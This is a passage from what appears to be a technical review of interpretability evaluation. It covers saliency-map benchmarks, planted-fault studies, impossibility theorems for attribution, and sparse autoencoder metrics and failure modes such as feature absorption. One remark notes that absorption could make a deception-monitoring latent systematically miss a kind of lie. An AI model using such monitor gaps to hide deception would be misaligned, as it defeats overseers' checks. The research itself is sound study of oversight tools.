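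A map could correctly show which pixels the original network used and still score badly, because the retrained network is a different network and can learn from other pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can lose many scattered pixels and still learn to recognise the class from the rest. The pattern of grey pixels may also help the retrained network, since a grey outline of a bird still shows its shape.

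Hooker and colleagues accepted that the benchmark is easier to interpret when accuracy falls. A large fall very likely means that the deleted pixels were informative, but a small one may mean either that they were useless or that other pixels carried the same information. They expected such duplication to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy at some level of deletion. The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad is therefore firmer evidence than the failure of the basic maps.

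Later work with the benchmark suggests that smoothing a map can raise its score, just as noise can improve a method's result on the randomisation test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied the benchmark to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, and found Grad-CAM among the best methods and integrated gradients weak, even though the latter satisfies completeness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similar split on the same dataset. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed, while Grad-CAM did well. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM owed some of its lead to its smooth patches, so they smoothed the maps of their own method, and its score rose to match Grad-CAM's.

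Retraining also takes a lot of compute. In 2019, researchers testing eight methods at five levels, with three runs each, trained 120 times on CIFAR-10 and lacked the resources to repeat the test on ImageNet.

### Checking the removal scores themselves

The retraining benchmark can rate a method as a whole but not its map of a single image. Someone who has to act on one prediction wants to know whether that map is accurate, so researchers still use deletion without retraining to test individual maps. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined how far such scores can be trusted. They could check only whether the scores were consistent, because they had no correct maps to compare with.

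They trained one network on CIFAR-10, to an accuracy of 86%, and scored maps for all 10,000 test images. They made the maps using the size of the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), SHAP and an edge detector. SHAP adapts a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. They computed AOPC twice, deleting the highest-ranked pixels first and then the lowest-ranked first. If a map is good, deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first should leave the output nearly unchanged. They replaced deleted pixels with either the average colour or random colours. They also deleted pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's score in the map with the change in the output, a measure called faithfulness.

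Changing the order of deletion reversed the ranking of the methods. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour, gradient times input did best if they deleted the highest-ranked pixels first and worst if they started with the lowest-ranked. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the lowest-ranked pixels were deleted first, even though an edge detector ignores the network. Both give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing such an area with the average colour removes little that identifies the object. Replacing the pixels along an edge with one colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible, so the same maps do poorly when the highest-ranked pixels are deleted first.

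The replacement colour also affected which method ranked first. When the researchers used random colours and deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, SHAP ranked first instead of gradient times input.

To measure whether different images led to the same ranking of methods, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement between the images' rankings and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. It equals 1 if every image ranks the methods identically and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues obtained in any version was 0.48, and without the edge detector, which most images placed consistently, it was 0.37. The average over thousands of images can therefore rank one method clearly above another and yet predict poorly which will do better on the next image.

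The scores also agreed poorly with each other. The correlation between faithfulness and AOPC, computed by deleting the highest-ranked pixels first, ranged from 0.00 for SHAP maps to 0.34 for maps of gradient size. If both scores measured how well a map reflects the network, they should have correlated strongly.

Tomsett and colleagues used a single small network and claimed only that such scores can be unreliable. They advised developers to use several scores and investigate why they differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy and reporting checklist from 2026, similarly advises researchers to treat no single score as authoritative and to report disagreements among scores.

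### Faults planted on purpose

Removal scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows which pixels the network used. If researchers train a network to rely on a particular cue, they know at least roughly which pixels it uses and can check whether the maps highlight them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault. For one, they pasted every bird in a set of training photographs onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds with no animal in them as sky or bamboo with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the wrong cue. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct answer.

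One version of the correct answer was a mask that gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The other weighted this mask by the map the method produced for the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the weighted mask, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps did identify the background. Against the plain mask, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that stood out on the retraining benchmark, scored only 0.06 and 0.08, even though VarGrad had the highest score of all against the weighted mask. So even with a planted fault, the evaluation of a method can depend on how the researcher defines the correct answer.

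The maps did less well on the other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much like those from a network trained with the right labels (SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99), so an engineer could hardly use them to find labelling errors. Resetting the weights in a network's upper layers hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods, as in the 2018 tests. The researchers also fed pictures of clothing to networks trained on other material. The maps often looked like those of a network trained on clothing, although their pixel rankings were mostly unrelated. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the network had not been trained on such images.

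The background was an easy case in one respect, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined a harder case. An engineer receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a tag that a hospital prints on its images. They asked whether the maps could alert her.

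They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted one of three cues in the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a slight background blur. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to an image moved the prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no cue did so more than 10% of the time. They tested four attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

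When the cue was known, they could inspect an image that contained it. In the hand X-rays, the maps of networks that relied on the tag had an average SSIM of 0.65 to 0.81 with the correct answer. Guided backpropagation scored highest, although it had done poorly in the randomisation tests. But the maps also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. Their similarity to the "tag only" answer was 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dogs. Guided backpropagation also produced the most false alarms on most of these measures. A bright spot over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

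None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. This may be partly because a heat map shows where the network responded but not what it responded to. A bright background could mean that the network recognised a lawn, a room or a slightly blurred texture.

When the cue is unknown, the engineer has only ordinary images without the tag, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that the sound and faulty networks gave for such images. If the maps look the same, she gets no warning. For the tag, guided backpropagation gave similar maps (similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.75), while the other three methods gave rather different ones (0.32 to 0.42). The researchers still concluded that none of the methods could reveal the unknown tag. The scores support this for guided backpropagation, but for the other three they show only that the maps differed. Maps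 from two networks can differ because of noise or harmless variations in training, and the engineer has no sound network to compare with. A map of an ordinary knee X-ray would give her no reason to suspect a tag in the corner of another image.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on that task. Results for text attribution also seem mixed. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text classifiers and found that a method's success depended on the task, the kind of shortcut and properties of the dataset.

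### People using the maps

Both planted-fault studies included experiments with people, because an algorithm that compares maps with a mask can't replace an engineer deciding whether to release a model.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling programs that recognise animals. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With either gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models.

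Participants were more doubtful about the model that relied on the background when they had gradient or SmoothGrad maps, and most of them said the map did not highlight what they had expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and gave its wrong predictions as the reason, hardly mentioning the maps. They also rejected models with reset weights or unfamiliar breeds because of the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues cautioned that this reliance on predictions might be specific to dogs, since many people can tell when a model has named the breed wrongly. People who cannot read X-rays could not check a model's predictions about them in the same way.

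The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. They also had a group that saw SmoothGrad maps, a control group that saw only the predictions, and two groups that saw other kinds of explanation. One kind, TCAV, scores how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as "tag" or "stripes". The other lists the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table shows the median ratings on the same scale from 1 to 5.

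| What participants saw | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations enabled uninformed participants to reject the faulty model, and that among informed participants only those with TCAV rejected it. Rejection is a demanding standard. In both groups, participants with maps rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, whereas those who saw only predictions rated it the same or higher. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more cautious. But their median rating of the faulty model was 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital would want a tester to reject such a model.

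The benefit in other experiments was similarly limited. In their 2020 survey, Adebayo and colleagues mention a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but gave them little help in predicting its output on new images. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's criteria, prediction is the more demanding test of an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), who found attribution maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images, which are easy to find and require no account of the network's reasoning.

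These experiments used particular methods, images and groups of people, so the failures they found might come from poor displays or inexperienced users. A proof that appeared in the same month as the second user study suggests that the attribution scores themselves cause some of the failures.

### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a theorem about all attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which here may be an average over several inputs. A method is linear, in their definition, if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. The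 theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input.

One feature is enough to see the difficulty. Let the baseline input be 0 and the actual input 2, and take three models:

- ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and is rising at 2.
- A model that climbs from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then follows 3 − x. It is also 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, but it is falling at 2.
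- 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the function that defeated the plain gradient earlier. It is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and is flat at 2.

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(2) − f(0), which is 1 for all three models. A user who sees only the score cannot tell whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Models that respond identically to raising x can also get different scores. The model |x − 1| is identical to ReLU(x − 1) for every x above 1, but it equals 1 at both 0 and 2, so its score is 0. The gradient at 2 correctly shows the local effect of raising x in all four models, with values of 1, −1, 0 and 1. The score of 1 correctly measures how far the output at 2 lies above the output at 0.

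The general theorem concerns a user who wants to distinguish two ways a model might respond to small changes in one feature, and who applies some rule to the attribution scores alone. Specificity is the rule's worst chance of a right answer over all models that behave in one way, and sensitivity is its worst chance over all models that behave in the other. For any complete and linear method and any rule,

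specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. For any two behaviours near the input, Bilodeau and colleagues constructed a pair of models that show those behaviours but receive the same score, which proves the result.

The construction assumes that the feature can vary around its present value, with some of the baseline lying outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes functions that behave as the user suspects near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks can represent such functions. If the user knows that the model is linear, the second assumption fails and most attribution methods give the right answer.

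Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew the kind of conclusion the theorem undermines. The study took SHAP-type scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival figures. A score of zero does not in general imply this, and |x − 1| is a counterexample.

### How far the theorem reaches in practice

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary trained networks resemble the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues gave evidence that many do. Part of their evidence is a proof about a family of very simple models, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. For baselines in a certain range, the sign of a complete and linear attribution score differs from the sign of the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

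They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to a feature at all. They found the true answers by changing the feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near random on images.

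The image result is limited because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and tested a sample of ten, whereas someone looking at a heat map attends to regions. This may be why the result seems so much worse than those of the planted-tag experiments, in which integrated gradients did highlight a tag that the network used. But according to Bilodeau and colleagues, the theorem extends to groups of features, so looking at regions doesn't restore the guarantee.

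*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a more hopeful view of groups. It also proves an impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but then proves a positive result for attributions that score groups instead of single features. The paper introduces a method of this kind, so the positive result is also an argument for that method.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommended defining the task first and then testing the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, the user can change the feature repeatedly and run the model each time. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect a response of size ε when the feature moves by up to δ. In their basic case, n runs at random points give no false alarms and detect a real response with probability

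1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a detection rate of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels, such as a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

If the engineer with the knee X-rays suspects the hospital tag, she can test it reliably without a map by altering the tag and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. But she has to choose which feature to alter, so this method cannot replace a tool that would lead her to suspect the tag in the first place.

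## Sparse autoencoders and the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity

The engineer with the knee X-rays needed a list of the concepts the network had learned, made without anyone naming them beforehand. Researchers studying language models tried to make such lists from activations, and the sparse autoencoder became their main tool.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the natural things to list. They are the individual entries of an activation in layers that apply a function such as ReLU to each entry separately. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many, called polysemantic, respond to the kind of mixture that Amodei recalled. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to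 academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers). Someone who sees that this neuron is active learns very little about the text.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

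The pentagon shows why features need to be rare. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144°. If only feature A is active, with strength 1, then reading along the five directions gives 1 for A, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. A small negative offset followed by a ReLU leaves only A's reading above zero. But if A and C are active together and B lies between them, B reads 0.62 while A and C read only 0.19 each, so the highest reading belongs to a feature that is absent. Overlapping storage is therefore useful only when features rarely occur together. Large networks can store many more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

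Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. Superposition also isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. The Anthropic team first tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain this using a language model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds to one kind, the model is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training lowers the loss, it favours the second neuron,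 even though that neuron is harder to interpret. The team therefore left the model unchanged and tried to untangle its activations after training.

### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, turns it into a much longer list f in which most entries are 0, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, b and c are offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of f is a latent. Column i of W_dec is a direction d_i in activation space, so the reconstruction is b plus a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Many of the papers call latents "features", which assumes that they match something the model represents.

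Training the autoencoder leaves the language model unchanged. It adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with total latent activity, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, a long enough list of latents could copy x and be no easier to read. Researchers would rather penalize the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They also hold every direction at length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the f_i and lengthening the d_i.

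Recovering a long list from a short one is possible only because most entries of the long list are 0. Stronger algorithms than the autoencoder exist for this problem, but Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder partly because it can handle billions of activations, and partly because a stronger method might extract structure that the language model cannot use.

"Towards Monosemanticity" trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The dictionaries, or full sets of latents, ranged in size from 512 to 131,072. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in this way. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text,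 so the latent's direction mattered to the model's output.

The method also led to unexpected findings. In a small dictionary, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents did. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text. When they repeated the procedure on a second model trained from different random starting weights, the latents had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest counterparts, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The researchers took no position on whether models are really built from features, but they thought this agreement suggested that features have some existence beyond a single model. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently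 developed the approach at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

Three numbers describe how well an autoencoder does its two jobs. L0 measures sparsity:

L0 = average over tokens of (the number of latents with f_i > 0).

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

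where x̄ is the mean activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that returns the mean every time.

Squared error treats every part of the activation alike, although the model may depend heavily on a small part. Loss recovered therefore measures the effect on the model's predictions. The researcher runs the model three times: intact, with the activations at one layer replaced by the reconstructions, and with those activations set to zero. Then

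loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − loss intact).

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, setting a whole layer's activations to zero raises it to 12, and replacing them with the reconstructions gives 2.2. The score is (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0), or 98%. But the loss still rose by 0.2, so the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability than before (e^−0.2 is about 0.82). Even a reconstruction that doubled the loss to 4.0 would score 80%, because zeroing the layer raises the loss so much.

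*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more natural scale, which expresses the damage from inserting an autoencoder as the computing power needed to train a model that predicts equally badly. The OpenAI researchers inserted their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, into GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but the resulting loss roughly matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The figure doesn't show what information the autoencoder lost, which may be the information that matters to someone searching for a rare and dangerous feature.

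### How the curve became the yardstick

For a given design and dictionary size, raising λ lowers L0 and worsens the reconstruction. Researchers can plot this trade-off as a curve by training several autoencoders with different values of λ and comparing L0 with explained variance or loss recovered. If one design reconstructs better than another at every L0, they call it a Pareto improvement.

The curve did not yet have this role in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a single number to guide their work and found nothing satisfactory. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but this generally did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. Autoencoders with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than much sparser ones. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, counted how often latents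 were active, checked the reconstruction error, and tested the method on artificial data where they knew the right answer.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They still had no "gold-standard" measure of quality, but had found that a low training loss tended to go with interpretable latents. They called the loss a useful though imperfect proxy that let them treat the search for features as a standard machine-learning problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim had anticipated this step, observing that once a formula is fixed, the only task left is to optimise it.

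The team measured how the loss fell with more compute and used the trend to decide how long to train a dictionary of 34 million latents. They also trained two smaller dictionaries. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. One latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

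The designs that followed in 2024 mostly tried to repair damage done by the L1 penalty. Suppose the right activity for a latent is a, and nothing else in the reconstruction changes. Training then chooses the f that minimises

(a − f)² + λf,

which is a − λ/2. With a = 3 and λ = 1 the latent reports 2.5. This systematic underestimate, called shrinkage, harms the reconstruction and brings no sparsity in return, because the latent is active either way.

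In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed shrinkage by splitting the encoder in two. One part determines whether a latent is active, and the other estimates how active it is. The penalty applies only to the first part. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, they reported the same reconstruction quality as the older design with half as many active latents. Because a gated autoencoder can take up to 50% more compute to train, they also compared it with the older design using a 50% larger dictionary, and the gated one still performed better.

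The researchers also acknowledged that an autoencoder could do well on L0 and loss recovered and still be useless for interpretability. So they had people experienced in the work rate 342 randomly chosen latents as interpretable (2 points), possibly interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0), mostly without knowing which design a latent came from. The gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with an interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the two kinds were similarly interpretable.

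Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* most active latents on each token and sets the others to 0, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. With 32,768 latents, it reconstructed better at a given L0 than the ReLU design and about as well as the gated one, and its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. With better starting weights and an extra training term that revives dead latents, only 7% of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

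*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, July 2024) introduced the JumpReLU sparse autoencoder, which gives each latent a threshold. Suppose a latent's raw signal is 3 when a concept is present and 0.5 when it is absent. A ReLU lets both through. Lowering the offset by 0.5 removes the false signal but reduces the 3 to 2.5, whereas a threshold of 1 gives 3 and 0. The training loss also directly penalizes the number of active latents. Moving the threshold slightly usually doesn't change the loss on a single token, so a single token gives no useful slope for training the threshold. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, at a rate that depends on the tokens whose signals lie close to the threshold, and the method estimates the slope from those tokens.

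JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, more faithfully than gated autoencoders at every sparsity level, and at least as faithfully as TopK autoencoders. They also took less compute to train than either. People and a language model again rated the latents of all three designs as similarly interpretable. Fewer than 0.06% of the latents in the dictionary were active on more than a tenth of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret.

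By October 2024 the curve had become routine. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a large collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, lists the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity among the "canonical metrics" and cites TopK's advantage on it as a reason for using that design. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) trains a single TopK autoencoder to work at many values of *k*. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, still gives avoiding shrinkage as the reason for choosing TopK.

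The steady improvement was useful because, if two designs give equally readable latents, researchers can read more of the model with the one that captures more of the activation. But the raters judged latents one at a time, mostly by the texts on which each was most active, so their ratings could not show whether the latents as a set divided up the activations sensibly.

### A perfect score that explains nothing

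Gao and colleagues pointed out that the curve stops being a useful measure when the dictionary can grow without limit. With one active latent per token, training can then assign a separate latent to every activation that occurs. L0 is 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, so no autoencoder could score better. But each latent identifies only a single activation, and the dictionary captures nothing that the activations have in common.

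Although real dictionaries are finite and nobody trains with one active latent, the example matters because enlarging the dictionary moves towards this limit and improves the trade-off curve whether or not the added latents are meaningful. For this reason, Gao and colleagues considered it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across dictionary sizes. They also said that a better curve was not the purpose of an autoencoder, and added other measures, including how well it recovers known features and how few output tokens each latent affects.

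Larger dictionaries generally did better on these measures too, so their advantage was not limited to the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. A higher L0, meaning more active latents, made each latent harder to explain as a pattern of tokens, but it improved the recovery of known features and narrowed the latents' effects on the output. These trends broke down once L0 approached the number of entries in the activation.

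Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a related problem in an early progress update. They kept the directions from trained autoencoders, discarded the encoders and recalculated which few latents should be active on each token. Directions from autoencoders trained with a high L0 were better than those from autoencoders trained with a low L0, even when the team used only a few at a time. Training for greater sparsity had apparently produced worse directions.

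### How sparsity hides a concept

Feature absorption is a more specific fault caused by the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents both "starts with S" and "snake" as directions, and an autoencoder has a latent for each. Of 100 words starting with S, 5 are "snake". The S latent is active on all 100 and the snake latent on 5, so the mean L0 over these words is 1.05.

Training can lower the mean L0 by changing what the snake latent adds to the reconstruction. If its direction becomes the sum of "snake" and "starts with S", the S latent can stay off for those 5 words. The S latent is then active on 95 words and the snake latent on 5, so the mean L0 falls to 1.00 and the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. But the S latent now misses 5% of the words it seems to stand for. Someone inspecting its strongest examples would still call it a clean latent for the letter, because every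 word that activates it does start with S.

The L1 penalty favours the same change. When two perpendicular directions of length 1 are both active at strength 1, the L1 norm of the activations is 2. A single latent of length 1 pointing along their sum needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. In a TopK autoencoder, the change frees one of the K active slots for another latent.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this fault absorption and showed it first on artificial data with four known features. One feature occurred 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rare features occur only when the common one did. The latent for the common feature now switched off whenever the rare one was present, and the latent for the rare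 feature represented the directions of both. The average number of active latents for that pair fell from 0.30 to 0.25. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

They then looked for it in Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. First letters make a convenient test because anyone can check the right answer and a linear probe can show whether the model represents the information. One latent appeared to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on the token "short", which the probe classified correctly. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. The "starts with S" component of its direction was only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount.

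To check that the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the word's first letter and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's answer by far the most. After they removed the "starts with S" part from that latent's direction, switching the latent off had no significant effect.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some L1 and TopK autoencoders they had trained on other models. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, which optimizing for the curve encourages. Their count is probably too low, because they included a case only if the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly took over their role. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a different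 token.

Sparser autoencoders, those with a low L0, tended to have first-letter latents that were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while those with a high L0 tended to miss fewer words but be wrong more often. No autoencoder in the set classified first letters as well as the linear probe.

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed gaps of this kind in 2023. Their Arabic latent did not activate on several instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another latent was active in exactly those places. They treated this as part of feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary divides into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Splitting can be harmless. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, which can be combined once both are found. In absorption, however, the missing cases are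 scattered among latents, possibly very many, whose obvious meaning is something else.

First letters are an unimportant concept, and the experiments do not show that a latent for deception would have such gaps. But the gaps can arise whenever one concept always comes with a broader one, as lying about money comes with lying. A monitor that tracked the latent for lying could then miss one kind of lie every time. Some later designs are meant to reduce the problem, such as Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

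### Whether latents are basic units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model has an ideal set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited size would return and smaller dictionaries summarize more coarsely. On that view, a larger dictionary brings researchers closer to the true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents could be such a set. The latents would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not made up of simpler units).

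"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether small dictionaries are complete by inserting latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. If a latent repeats what the small dictionary already covers, the reconstruction gets worse because the same information is counted twice. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added something new. Some latents made the reconstruction worse and others improved it. Latents whose directions were unlike any in the small dictionary tended to improve it, so the small dictionaries had missed some information entirely, rather than only representing it more coarsely.

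Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. A latent for Einstein split into latents including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". To explain why training would produce such compounds, they use the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own latent, such as "blue square", which lowers L0 from 2 to 1. Its reconstruction is equally good, so it scores better on the trade-off curve. But it no longer has a latent for blue, so checking whether the model represented that colour would require looking at three latents.

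This is a smaller problem than it may seem. The second autoencoder has its own sparsity penalty, so "scientist" isn't necessarily more basic than "Einstein", and a person may find the Einstein latent more useful. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether basic units exist at all, but they expected autoencoders to remain useful without them. They advised researchers to train several sizes and keep whichever suits the task at hand, which means not choosing a dictionary by its position on the reconstruction-sparsity curve.

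## Automated interpretability scores

Reconstruction and sparsity do not measure whether people can understand the latents. Researchers judged this by reading the texts on which each latent was most active, but nobody can do that for millions of latents. An automated interpretability score uses a language model instead. It measures how well the model can use a written description of a latent to predict when that latent is active.

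### Describing a neuron and predicting its activity

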